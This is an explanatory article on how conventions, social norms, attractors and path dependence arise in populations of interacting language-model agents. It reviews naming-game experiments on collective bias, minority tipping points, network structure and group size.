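# How social norms and stable patterns of behaviour emerge among interacting AI agents

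## Conventions, norms, attractors and path dependence

AI agents that interact repeatedly often come to behave alike. Groups have settled on one word for an object, rules about who deserves help and a recognisable style of conversation, none of which a programmer chose. Researchers study such patterns in laboratory games, simulated towns and a public social network whose members are programs. They take most of their vocabulary from older fields. "Convention" and "social norm" come from philosophy and economics, "attractor" and "basin of attraction" from the mathematics of changing systems, and "path dependence" from economics. Each term has a fairly exact meaning in its original field, and that meaning determines what an experiment must show to establish that a group of agents has a norm, or that its early history settled the outcome.

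### What a language-model agent is

An AI agent is a program that observes, decides and acts over several steps. Most of the agents in this research run on a large language model, a system trained on a vast body of text to produce more text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides such an agent into the model and a "harness", the ordinary code around it. The harness assembles the text that goes into the model (the prompt), carries out any action the reply calls for, stores the result and starts again.

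The model itself usually stays the same throughout, and it can respond only to its context, meaning all the text it receives at one step. What the agent "remembers" is text that the harness puts back into that context. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) calls the rule about what to keep a "memory policy". One policy appends every new turn to a transcript, while another keeps only the latest output. Most working systems fall somewhere between, with a window of recent text or a running summary. If the harness keeps only the last five rounds of a game, the agent can no longer see earlier rounds, although their effects may persist in the other agents' current behaviour.

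Agents need only a simple mechanism to interact. One agent's harness copies another agent's output into its model's context, the model replies, and the other agent's harness does the same with the reply. On a message board, a single post can enter the contexts of thousands of agents. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, stress that every agent influences others and is influenced by them at the same time.

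### Conventions

Two drivers approach each other on a road with no markings and no traffic law. If both keep to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass safely. If they choose differently, they crash. Give each driver 1 for passing and 0 for crashing, and write the payoff of the driver in the rows first:

| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
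| **Keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning neither driver can gain by changing sides alone. The table gives no reason to prefer one outcome over the other.

The philosopher David Lewis based his 1969 account of convention on games like this, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it as arguably still the received view in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his conditions. In a recurring situation, everyone follows a regularity and expects everyone else to follow it. They have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. Everyone wants general conformity, provided that at least all but one conform. They would also want general conformity to some other, incompatible regularity on the same terms. Lewis also required all this to be common knowledge: everyone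 knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. *The Economics of Convention* (1996), by the economist H. Peyton Young, defines a convention more briefly as behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing".

Lewis's requirement that a convention have an alternative rules out behaviour such as eating, which everybody does but which has no other arrangement that people could have settled on. His condition of common knowledge fits AI agents worst, since it is hard to say what a language model knows about what another one knows. Philosophers had objected to this condition, and to Lewis's other requirements about participants' mental states, long before anyone tried to apply them to software. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people whose religion teaches that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that they still speak by convention, because they could have learnt another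 language with similar effort and it would have served them as well. On Burge's view, whether a convention is arbitrary depends on the situation rather than on what the participants believe. This view suits experiments with agents, because a researcher can check that a second word would have worked equally well without first establishing what the model believes.

Arbitrariness may also come in degrees. Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, and separately Cailin O'Connor, have argued that it depends on how likely a given solution was to emerge. If a population would have settled on the same word ninety-nine times in a hundred, that word is a convention only in a weak sense.

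### Social norms

Queueing looks like driving on one side of the road, in that people do it because others do it. The incentives differ, though. Suppose two people reach a counter together. Pushing in while the other waits is worth 3, waiting in turn is worth 2 to each, a scramble in which both push is worth 1, and waiting while the other pushes is worth 0. Pushing then pays better whatever the other person does, so both push and get 1 where they could have had 2. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Now let anyone who pushes past a waiting person meet disapproval that costs them 2:

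| One person's payoff | Other queues | Other pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Queue** | 2 | 0 |
| **Push, no disapproval** | 3 | 1 |
| **Push, with disapproval** | 1 | 1 |

With disapproval, it is better to queue if the other person queues, but still better to push if they push. The numbers are only illustrative, but the idea comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. She argues in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014) that a norm of cooperation turns a game of conflict into a coordination game with two equilibria, one where everyone follows the norm and one where nobody does.

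Payoffs alone cannot show whether a person conforms to avoid failing to coordinate or to avoid punishment, so Bicchieri defines norms by the expectations behind them. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what a sufficiently large part of the group does. Normative expectations are beliefs about what a sufficiently large part of the group thinks one *ought* to do, and may punish one for not doing. A social norm exists where people prefer to conform on condition that they hold both kinds of expectation. A convention needs only the empirical kind. For example, a driver who expects other drivers to keep left has enough reason to keep left too. But someone who expects others to stay in a queue has, if anything, a reason to skip it, and waits because of what the others would think and do.

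Drivers would keep to the agreed side of the road even without the law or the objections of the people they would otherwise endanger, but the presence of both makes driving an imperfect example. Queueing is imperfect too. In *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008) put scenarios of queue-jumping to fans of the rock band who were waiting overnight for places near the stage. As The Psychologist reported, the fans said they would be just as upset by someone who barged in behind them, which would not directly affect their own place, as by someone who barged in ahead. That looks like a norm and not mere self-interest, although the researchers added that any disorder might eventually threaten everyone's position. Young (2007), in *Social Norms*, uses "norm" for both kinds of rule because he thinks the gradations are so numerous. The words should be kept apart for AI agents, because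 a population can easily show the first kind of expectation without any sign of the second.

People can also be wrong about what others believe. Bicchieri describes groups in which most members privately dislike a norm but keep obeying it because they see everyone else obey and conclude that the others approve. A survey of private opinions therefore will not reveal whether a norm exists. A record of behaviour will not reveal it either, because the behaviour may only be a shared habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does whether or not others do. To tell a habit from a norm, a researcher has to change what people expect of one another and see whether their behaviour changes.

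### Attractors and basins

An attractor is a state that a system moves towards from many starting points and returns to after a small disturbance. For example, if a surface has two valleys with a ridge between them, a ball released on the left of the ridge rolls to the bottom of the left valley. It rolls back there after a gentle tap, but a hit hard enough to carry it over the ridge leaves it at the bottom of the other valley. The bottom of each valley is an attractor, and all the starting points that lead to it make up its basin of attraction.

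An attractor can also be a bounded set of states. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) studies self-maintaining patterns, called creatures, in a simulated world named Lenia. A creature can drift and turn and still be the same creature, so its attractor is a family of states. A conversation might behave similarly if its topic changes while its style stays the same.

Coordination games also have attractors. Let *p* be the share of drivers who keep right. A driver who meets others at random earns *p* on average by keeping right and 1 − *p* by keeping left, so keeping right is better whenever *p* is above one half. If drivers adjust to what they have seen, the population moves towards everyone keeping right when *p* starts above one half, and towards everyone keeping left when it starts below. These two conventions are the attractors, and the boundary between them is at *p* = ½.

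The tipping point between two conventions need not be at an even split, and the better convention may have the smaller basin of attraction. Young discusses a choice between two kinds of money, each with some value as jewellery as well as in trade. Suppose coins are worth 5 in trade if the partner also uses coins, plus 1 as jewellery whatever the partner does, while shells are worth 2 in trade and 3 as jewellery. A population that uses only coins gets 6 per person, and one that uses only shells gets 5. But with a share *p* of coin users, coins earn 5*p* + 1 and shells earn 2(1 − *p*) + 3, so coins are the better choice only when *p* exceeds 4/7, and shells have the larger basin. In the models Young describes, agents mostly choose the best reply to what others did last time, sometimes keep their old choice, and very occasionally choose at random. Over a long enough time, such a population spends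 nearly all of it using the money with the higher sum of trade value and twice jewellery value. That sum is 7 for coins and 8 for shells, so the population uses shells nearly all the time, even though each person would get more if everyone used coins.

Writers on AI agents often use "attractor" loosely, for any state in which conversations tend to end up. The strict sense requires evidence of two kinds:

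- the system approaches the state from many different starts;
- after a small disturbance, it goes back.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran debates between pairs of models and found that two copies of one model tend to finish in a region characteristic of that model. They call these regions "attractor-like" and acknowledge that this is a loose analogy with the mathematics. They repeated the debates across topics, roles and random seeds, which helps show whether different starting points lead to the same region. Testing whether a settled conversation returns to its region after a disturbance would require a different experiment.

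Such an experiment also needs a comparison with undisturbed conversations. Kaplanski fed a model, gpt-4o-mini, its own output for 30 steps, and ran the same starting prompt twice without interference. About 35 per cent of the time, the two runs finished in different groups of end states, purely because the model picks its words partly at random. A disturbed run that finishes in a different group might therefore have done so without the disturbance. Ecologists have long had this problem with lakes and grasslands, and have developed stricter criteria for alternative stable states.

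The two valleys also illustrate hysteresis, in which raising a pressure causes a change that returning the pressure to its former level does not undo. If the surface is slowly tilted to the right, the left valley eventually flattens out and the ball rolls into the right one. When the surface is tilted back to its original position, the left valley reappears, but the ball stays on the right.

### Path dependence

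Where the ball rests depends on where it started. Path dependence means that the outcome also depends on the order of earlier events, not only on present conditions. The standard toy model is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. You draw a ball at random, return it with another of the same colour, and repeat.

The first draw is red with probability 1/2. Suppose that it is. The urn now holds two reds and a blue, so the second draw is red with probability 2/3. If red comes up again, the urn holds three reds and a blue, and the chance of a third red is 3/4. Three reds in a row therefore have a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The sequence red, red, blue has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the two other orders with a single blue come to 1/12 as well, which makes 1/4 for two reds altogether. The same sums hold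 with the colours swapped. If one simply returns each ball and adds nothing, the draws are independent, like tosses of a fair coin, and the picture is quite different:

| Reds in three draws | Pólya urn | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The gap widens with more draws. After a hundred independent draws, the number of reds lies between 40 and 60 about 96 per cent of the time. In the urn, every total from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so the chance of landing in that range is about 21 per cent. The share of reds settles within each run, but at a value that differs from run to run. Someone who watched a single urn reach 80 per cent red and stay there could conclude that the urn favours red, and only repeated runs from the same start would correct the mistake. Someone who watched a single population of agents settle on a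 convention could make the same mistake about the agents, and would need repeated runs to correct it.

Red-red-blue and blue-red-red produce identical urns, so the odds of later draws depend on how many of each colour have come up, not on their order. Early draws shift those odds more than later ones do. The first red raises the chance of another red from 1/2 to 2/3, while one more red in an evenly split urn of 102 balls raises it by about half a percentage point.

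The economic idea of path dependence comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's studies of increasing returns in the 1980s. Increasing returns means that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. The order in which people adopt can then change the outcome, even if the people and their tastes stay the same. For example, suppose two buyers lean towards technology A and two lean towards B, but each will choose the other technology if it is two users ahead. If the two who lean towards A arrive first, A leads by two, the others follow, and A takes all four. If the two who lean towards B arrive first, B takes all four. If the two kinds of buyer alternate, the market splits evenly.

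Young applies similar reasoning to conventions, which he says often grow out of accumulated precedents, and he traces Europe's driving rules in this way. He also gives the example of railway gauges in New South Wales and Victoria, whose tracks had different widths. For a long time, every train between Sydney and Melbourne needed a mechanical switch, and the arrangement lasted even though everyone could see it was inconvenient. In Young's models, however, random departures from a convention occasionally accumulate until the population shifts quickly to another, ending a long period of stability.

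### Three reasons why agents behave alike

All of this applies only once we know why the agents agree. Ferrarotti and colleagues write the next internal state of agent *i* as *h*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ), where *e*ᵢ is what the agent observes of its environment, *d*ᵢ is what it has received from other agents, and *f*ᵢ is how the agent turns the two into a state. Agents can reach similar states because of any of these three terms.

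Shared training works through *f*ᵢ. Language models acquire habits and social expectations from their training text, and copies of one model have the same ones. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) discusses an experiment in which a model read a list of unanimous wrong answers, supposedly from other participants, before giving its own. In many cases it abandoned an answer that it got right when asked alone. The other participants were lines of text that could not react to the model, so it already had the tendency to conform and did not learn it from the group.

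A shared environment works through *e*ᵢ. Anagnou and Salge note that drinking at the only water source in a dry landscape is not a norm just because every animal does it. Similarly, a thousand agents may agree only because they have the same instructions and are reading the same web page.

Only influence, the *d*ᵢ term, makes a pattern socially emergent. To test for it, researchers run the same agents under the same conditions without letting them see one another's choices, which removes the term and gives an independent baseline. If 80 out of 100 agents say "blue" in isolation, 80 out of 100 saying "blue" in a group is no evidence of a convention.

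In practice the three mix. Anagnou and Salge cite Young's data from over 300 Indian villages, where landowners and labourers commonly split the crop. Uncertain harvests help to explain why they share it, since sharing spreads the risk, but not how much each side gets. Almost everyone within a village used the same terms, and the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall. Pricing algorithms show a similar mix. In a simulated market, learning programs came to hold prices above the competitive level and to punish undercutting with temporary price wars. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, they arrived at different prices.

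Agents can influence each other's behaviour without making the outcome depend on history. High-speed trading firms between Chicago and New York cut the round trip of a signal from 16 milliseconds to 13 with a dedicated cable, and then to 8.5 with microwave links. Only competition gave them a reason to pay for these upgrades. Yet Anagnou and Salge do not count the race as a norm, because the firms could not have settled on a slower arrangement. The first firm to speed up would have broken it, so the same race would happen again if the market restarted under the same rules.

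## The naming game: how language models agree on an arbitrary word

Unlike the trading firms, which could reach only one outcome, players of the naming game can reach many. Two members of a group meet, each proposes a name for the same thing, and they find out whether the names match. Each then meets other members. Any name would do, and nobody sees what the whole group is doing. Luc Steels introduced the game for artificial agents in 1995. In 2015 Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli tried it with people. The players settled on a single name when anyone could meet anyone, but not when each person had only a few fixed neighbours. In 2018 they and two colleagues found that a minority who stuck to a different name could convert the rest once it made up about a quarter of the group.

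Baronchelli has since helped adapt both experiments to language models. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) used Meta's Llama 2, 3 and 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The standard population had 24 agents, all copies of one model. At each step the program drew two agents at random and showed each the same ten letters in a freshly shuffled order. Each agent picked one letter, and both gained 100 points if their letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. For each of its last five interactions, an agent's memory held its own letter, its partner's letter, the payoff and its running score.

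The prompt describes a game of 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2", and the agent must decide which letter Player 1 should pick to maximise its own points. The prompt does not mention a population or changes of partner. Agents get no reward for agreement across the group and no information about how common each letter is.

### How pairs add up to a group

An example with four agents and two letters, Q and M, shows how agreement can spread when no agent is aiming for it. In the table below, the agents pair up anew in each round. The percentages are the chances of each choice given what the agent has in memory, as Ashery and colleagues measured them for Llama 3.1.

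| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q (49%) | M (51%) | M (51%) | M (51%) | 1 and 2 miss, 3 and 4 match |
| 2 | M (95%) | Q (99.5%) | M (99%) | M (99%) | 1 and 3 match, 2 and 4 miss |
| 3 | M (100%) | M (85%) | M (99.9%) | Q (84%) | 1 and 4 miss, 2 and 3 match |
| 4 | M | M | M | M | any pair matches |

After a match, the model nearly always repeats its letter. After a miss in its first round, it nearly always takes its partner's letter. These two habits alone would never bring the group to agreement, because when an M-player and a Q-player miss, they swap letters. Each of the first three rounds therefore has exactly one Q. The longer memory ends the swapping. By round 4, agent 1 has met M twice and Q once, so it can stay with M after its miss while agent 4 moves to M.

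Ashery and colleagues give exact chances only up to the third round, so the last row assumes that each agent plays the letter its partners have used most. Game theorists call this rule fictitious play. It is a reasonable guess because *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) found that it fitted the choices of another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, better than the simple rule of repeating whichever choice had earned the highest reward.

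In the full experiment, matches were rare at first. Several letters stayed about equally popular for a while, and then one quickly took over. With three of the four models, the agents agreed on a letter by population round 15 (population rounds scale the number of interactions to the size of the group). With Llama 2, they took longer. Llama 3 populations also agreed when Ashery and colleagues raised the number of agents to 200 or offered all 26 letters of the alphabet.

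### A bias that single agents do not show

The letters did not win about equally often over many runs, as they would have if they were interchangeable. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, populations settled on A because single agents with empty memories overwhelmingly pick A. Cases where single agents have no such preference are more interesting. Ashery and colleagues asked each model thousands of times to choose between Q and M with an empty memory, and then ran 40 populations of each model.

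| Model | Single agents choosing M | Populations settling on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

None of the percentages differs significantly from an even split. If anything, Llama 3 agents leaned slightly towards Q, yet all of their populations chose M. Claude's 26 to 14 split is much weaker evidence, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time. The result also depends on the choice of letters. Llama 3 populations all chose X over Y but split 24 to 16 between F and J, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time.

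A score of 40 to 0 suggests that the outcome depended very little on history, so by the standard of Simons, Zollman and O'Connor, M is a convention only in a weak sense for Llama 3 and 3.1. Claude's populations, in which either letter could win, are closer to Lewis's idea of a convention.

The bias comes from how a model responds to a mixed record. Llama 3.1 favours neither letter at first, and still favours neither in its second interaction, because repeating after a match and copying after a miss work about equally well for both letters. The bias appears in the third interaction. An agent that played M against Q and missed, then played Q against M and missed again, next plays M 85 per cent of the time. With the letters exchanged, a neutral agent would play Q 85 per cent of the time, but Llama 3.1 does so only 45 per cent of the time.

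The gap is smaller when a match comes before a miss. The model then switches from Q to M 94 per cent of the time, and from M to Q 84 per cent of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely records, the chance of playing M is now 56 per cent. Agents therefore meet M more often than Q and match on it more often, and a match makes an agent more likely to keep playing the same letter. Testing an agent with an empty memory cannot detect this preference, because it appears only in response to a record of play with partners. The bias therefore depends on both the agents' shared training and their influence on one another.

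The bias does not seem to depend on the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant. Ashery and colleagues gave the raw version of Llama 3.1 two random six-character strings. The model was initially neutral between them, but in the second interaction it already favoured one by 63 to 37. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) shows that the bias also changes with the number of agents.

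### How many dissenters it takes

To test how stable an agreed letter is, Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with successful rounds on one letter. They then added agents that always played the other letter and looked for the smallest number of them that could make the rest switch.

| Model | Population | Dissenters needed to overturn M | Dissenters needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
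| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

With fewer dissenters than this, the population stayed mixed. The letter that populations prefer is usually harder to dislodge, sometimes by a very large margin. A group of 16 dissenters out of 24 agents is a majority. The comparison between models is rough because each figure is based on three to ten runs, and the Llama 3 agents remembered three interactions while the others remembered five.

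The zero is the most informative entry. A Llama 3.1 population that starts with every agent on Q, and with only successes in memory, moves to M without any dissenters. Universal agreement on Q is therefore not an attractor for this model, although it could look like one at the start. Agreement on M does behave like an attractor, since the population fluctuates but returns to M when a single agent is committed to Q.

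Claude's threshold is close to the quarter found in people, but this seems to be a coincidence. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, repeated the design with smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Of the seven for which a threshold could be estimated, two had thresholds of 20 per cent, just under the human range of 21 to 25, and five had thresholds of 30 per cent or more. Two others did not tip even at 40 per cent.

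### Fixed neighbours and longer memories

In all of these populations, any agent could meet any other. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert instead gave each of 16 agents three permanent neighbours and tested eight network layouts. Four layouts, labelled "decentralized", spread the links across the whole group. The other four, labelled "centralized", were more centralised or grouped agents into clusters with few links between them. Agents remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 interactions. The payoffs were the same as in Ashery and colleagues' experiments, and the pool again had ten letters. They ran each combination of layout and memory length 18 times, for 432 runs in total.

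| Network and memory | Pairs matching at the end | Interactions until the run settled |
|---|---|---|
| Spread out, memory of 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Spread out, memory of 10 | 85% | 615 |
| Clustered, memory of 2 | 94% | 926 |
| Clustered, memory of 10 | 89% | 190 |

Groups with spread-out links and short memories came closest to full agreement. Clustered groups with long memories settled fastest, but on several letters at once, because each neighbourhood quickly fixed on its own. Clustered groups with short memories took longest to settle. Longer memory left more letters in use in both kinds of network. Agents on the bridges between clusters did worst in all eight layouts, presumably because they kept receiving contradictory evidence, which a long memory preserves.

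A group can be split between two conventions and still have a high rate of matches, so measuring only how well pairs of agents coordinate does not reveal the split. For example, sixteen agents with three neighbours each have 24 links between them. If half the group uses C, the other half uses D, and only two links join the halves, then 22 of the 24 links produce matches, a success rate of 92 per cent.

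*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated much larger populations, with 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Running that many models would cost too much, so the agents drew words according to probabilities that researchers had extracted from four models. The agents chose between two words, such as "he" and "she", and remembered five interactions.

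Agreement took up to twelve times as long when links between agents were sparse, but the sparseness rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. One exception was GPT-4o with "he" and "she". "She" won at least 95 per cent of runs when any two agents could interact, but when each agent had four fixed neighbours, "he" won 71 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000.

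Restricting agents to a fixed network can also help them agree. Llama 3.1 populations choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed when any agent could interact with any other, but always did when each agent had four fixed neighbours. The effect disappeared when Passaro and colleagues kept the number of neighbours the same but reshuffled them before every interaction, so agreement required lasting relationships, not just few partners.

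Dissenters' positions in a network matter even more than their number. Passaro and colleagues built one network in which a few agents, the hubs, had far more links than the rest. The median share of dissenters needed to overturn a word was 3 per cent when the dissenters were hubs, 16 per cent when they were placed at random, and 35 per cent when they were the least connected agents. A threshold measured in a fully mixed group could therefore be badly wrong for a network with hubs.

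### People and agents together

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people and agents in the same groups of 24. There was no list of words. In each of 40 rounds, randomly paired partners wrote one sentence describing the same ambiguous tangram, a figure made of simple geometric pieces. They then saw each other's sentence and earned more the closer the two were in meaning. The people knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many agents there were, if any. A score from a language-analysis program, with 1 for identical meaning, measured how similar the final descriptions were:

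| Share of agents | 0% | 12.5% | 33.3% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of final descriptions | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Chen and colleagues interpret this as three regimes, in which a few agents help people to agree, a middling number hinders agreement, and a large majority restores it but decides what is agreed. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The five conditions had 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 people, which amounts to one group for each share of agents. The statistical tests compare individuals within those groups, who had been influencing each other for 40 rounds. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much five all-human groups would have differed from one another.

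The finding about who moved towards whom is better supported, because it held in three separate groups. Wherever agents made up a third or more of the group, people moved further towards the agents' opening descriptions than agents moved towards people's. The wording also changed with the number of agents. The group with three agents ended up with words like "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 ended up with "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". People in the group with 18 agents reported less agreement with the final description they had helped to produce.

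Much of this could come from shared training. The agents were copies of one model, and their descriptions resembled one another before anyone interacted. At 75 per cent agents, the group's "convention" may be largely what the agents would have written anyway, with six people joining in. The agents' consistency also seems to matter. When Chen and colleagues switched to a smaller model whose descriptions varied more from round to round, a group with one-third agents reached a similarity of 0.73 instead of 0.53.

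### Do the models already know the game?

The naming game has a large scientific literature, which is presumably in language models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed the rules to 14 models and asked whether they resembled anything familiar. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a successful choice should be repeated. Fewer correctly predicted how the game would end. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the populations may only be reproducing published results. They also object that the code trims an agent's list of words to the last match, so the agent trivially picks the same word again.

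The original team, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, answered in a *Reply* (2025). They asked models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and the models always answered one player. In Barrie and Törnberg's own example, GPT-4.1 predicted that the players would "lock in" to their first match. If agents did that, different pairs would lock in to different letters and the group would never agree. The models recognise a two-player game, and following the textbook advice for that game would prevent the group-wide agreement it is supposed to explain. The trimming treats all words alike, so it cannot produce a preference for one of them.

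This seems right about the bias and the dissenters, since knowing the game gives an agent no reason to prefer M to Q or to give up a word that has always worked. It seems less convincing about agreement itself, which depends a lot on repeating a success and copying after a failure, habits that may well come from training. The models' answers also rule out Lewis's common knowledge, because an agent that believes it has one partner cannot expect anything of a population. On Burge's view, the shared letter can still be a convention.

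A simpler worry is that agents might agree without any knowledge of the game, just because they share a preference for a particular name. Bin Tareaf first showed every agent the same ten names in the same order. In the five models with complete records, the agents matched in all of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list. When each agent got its own shuffled list, the same five models needed 75 to 129 interactions to meet the test for a convention, up from 50, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. They still settled on the same name, which suggests that the agents did negotiate somewhat but the result was almost predetermined.

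Ashery and colleagues shuffled their lists from the start and checked for first-choice preferences, so this problem does not affect their results for Q and M. Their ten-letter results for Llama 3 and 3.1 are more vulnerable to it, because single agents of both models favoured some of those letters.

### Does the reward explain the agreement?

The prompt sets a reward for matching, and the agents end up matching. Anagnou and Salge point out that researchers have known since Steels's work in 1995 that such rewards produce conventions. They therefore argue that the experiment cannot show where language models' norms come from. The game also doesn't involve norms in Bicchieri's sense, because an agent that fails to match loses points but other agents cannot disapprove.

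Two later experiments changed the reward. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, removed it. Each agent keeps a list of words. A speaker sends one of its words, and the listener's model answers yes or no to adding it. The prompt mentions no points or goal. Populations of up to 150 agents still settled on a single word with all three models tested, although one model did not get there in the time allowed at its least random setting. But after every "yes", the program deletes all the other words from both agents' lists, so the push towards agreement now comes from the code instead of the prompt.

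When Bin Tareaf reversed the reward, so that agents gained by choosing different names, the agents still tended to choose the same one. The reward for matching therefore cannot fully explain the conventions in these small models. The agents failed to respond to the changed incentive, as they would if they shared a preference for one name. Rewarding matches also does not guarantee agreement, since two of the twelve models formed no convention even under the ordinary reward.

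Anagnou and Salge's objection holds for agreement itself, which is unsurprising when the rules reward it, but is much weaker against the other results. Q and M earn the same points, so the payoffs cannot explain why Llama 3 populations always choose M, or why one dissenter in 48 can overturn Q when overturning M takes six. They also cannot explain why the same 16 agents agree on one network and split on another.

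## How group size changes what a population settles on

Most of the live naming-game populations had 24 agents, an arbitrary number. Two 2026 papers varied the group size and seem to reach opposite conclusions. In the first, the larger the group, the more certain it was to settle on one particular word. In the second, larger groups failed to agree at all.

### Replacing the model with a table

The first paper is *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, by Ariel Flint (the Ashery of the earlier experiments), Luca Maria Aiello, Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Andrea Baronchelli. It keeps the rules of the naming game, with two words to choose from and a memory of five interactions. Group sizes ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir, writing for Flint's university. At the million-agent scale, the researchers replaced live models with stored choice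 probabilities, a shortcut also used in the large network simulations.

An agent's choice depends only on what it remembers. With two words, a remembered interaction can take four forms, since the agent and its partner each said one word or the other. There is one empty memory, 4 memories of a single interaction, 16 of two, and so on up to 1,024 of five, which makes 1,365 in all. Flint and colleagues put every one of them to the model and read off the scores, *w*₁ and *w*₂, that it gave the two words at the point where its answer belongs. The chance of the first word is then

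*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*₁ − *w*₂)/*T*))

where *T* is the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. At their setting of 0.5, a word that leads by one point has an 88 per cent chance. In the simulation, each agent looks up its current memory in the resulting table and draws a word with the listed probability.

To check the shortcut, Flint and colleagues used Microsoft's Phi-4 to generate 1,000 answers for each of the 64 possible memories of three interactions. The answers differed significantly from the table in 4 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance at the 5 per cent level they used.

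### Amplified, created and reversed preferences

They first ran groups of 24, using Phi-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B (Qwen for short). Each model played with eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning, 1,000 times per pair. Interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways, and both Llama and GPT-4o showed all three:

| Effect | Word pair | One agent, empty memory | Group of 24 |
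|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | American / Mexican | leans to "Mexican" | settles on "Mexican" more often than the lean suggests |
| Creation | White / African | neutral | favours "African" |
| Reversal | straight / gay | leans to "straight" | favours "gay" |

A group can reverse its agents' initial preference because that preference governs only each agent's first choice. If an agent's later responses to matches and misses favour one word, as they did with Q and M, a strong enough asymmetry can outweigh an initial preference for the other. In a standard simulated naming game, where each agent has a fixed bias that its memory cannot alter, groups only amplify the bias.

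The outcome also varied by model. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", yet Qwen and Phi groups favoured "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups favoured "his". Llama groups were the most extreme, settling on the same word almost every time for each pair. GPT-4o groups showed only mild collective effects at this size.

### Why chance decides in small groups

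For every model and word pair, the favoured word, which Flint and colleagues call the "strong" word, won more often as the group grew, until it won every run that reached agreement. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about ten thousand for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a test on four agents would have missed it.

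A toy model shows why size has this effect. Suppose that everyone first picks one of two words by tossing a fair coin. The group then moves to the strong word if at least 45 per cent picked it, and to the weak word otherwise. The table compares this toy with GPT-4o's results for "White" and "African":

| Agents | Toy model: strong word wins | GPT-4o: "African" wins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 59.9% |
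| 10 | 62% | 72.0% |
| 100 | 86% | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 100% |

The tipping point is 45 per cent at every group size. Ten coin tosses often split four to six, which is uneven enough for the weak word to win, but a thousand tosses almost never land five percentage points away from an even split. In real groups, chance can also affect many later interactions, and those effects also average out more in larger groups.

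*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) describes the contest between options using two terms from genetics. Drift is change caused by random sampling, and selection is a consistent advantage for one option. In the paper's model, each agent has a set of probabilities over words. A speaker draws a word from its own set, and the listener shifts its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards that word. Each exchange randomly shifts the group's average, and the typical squared size of that shift is of order α²/*N*², where *N* is the number of agents. A round has *N* exchanges, so drift per round is of order α²/*N*. Drift therefore fades as the group grows, while the effect of a consistent bias persists. GPT-4o agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat" followed this pattern. With 8 agents the winner varied from run to run, and with 800 it was consistently "Cat".

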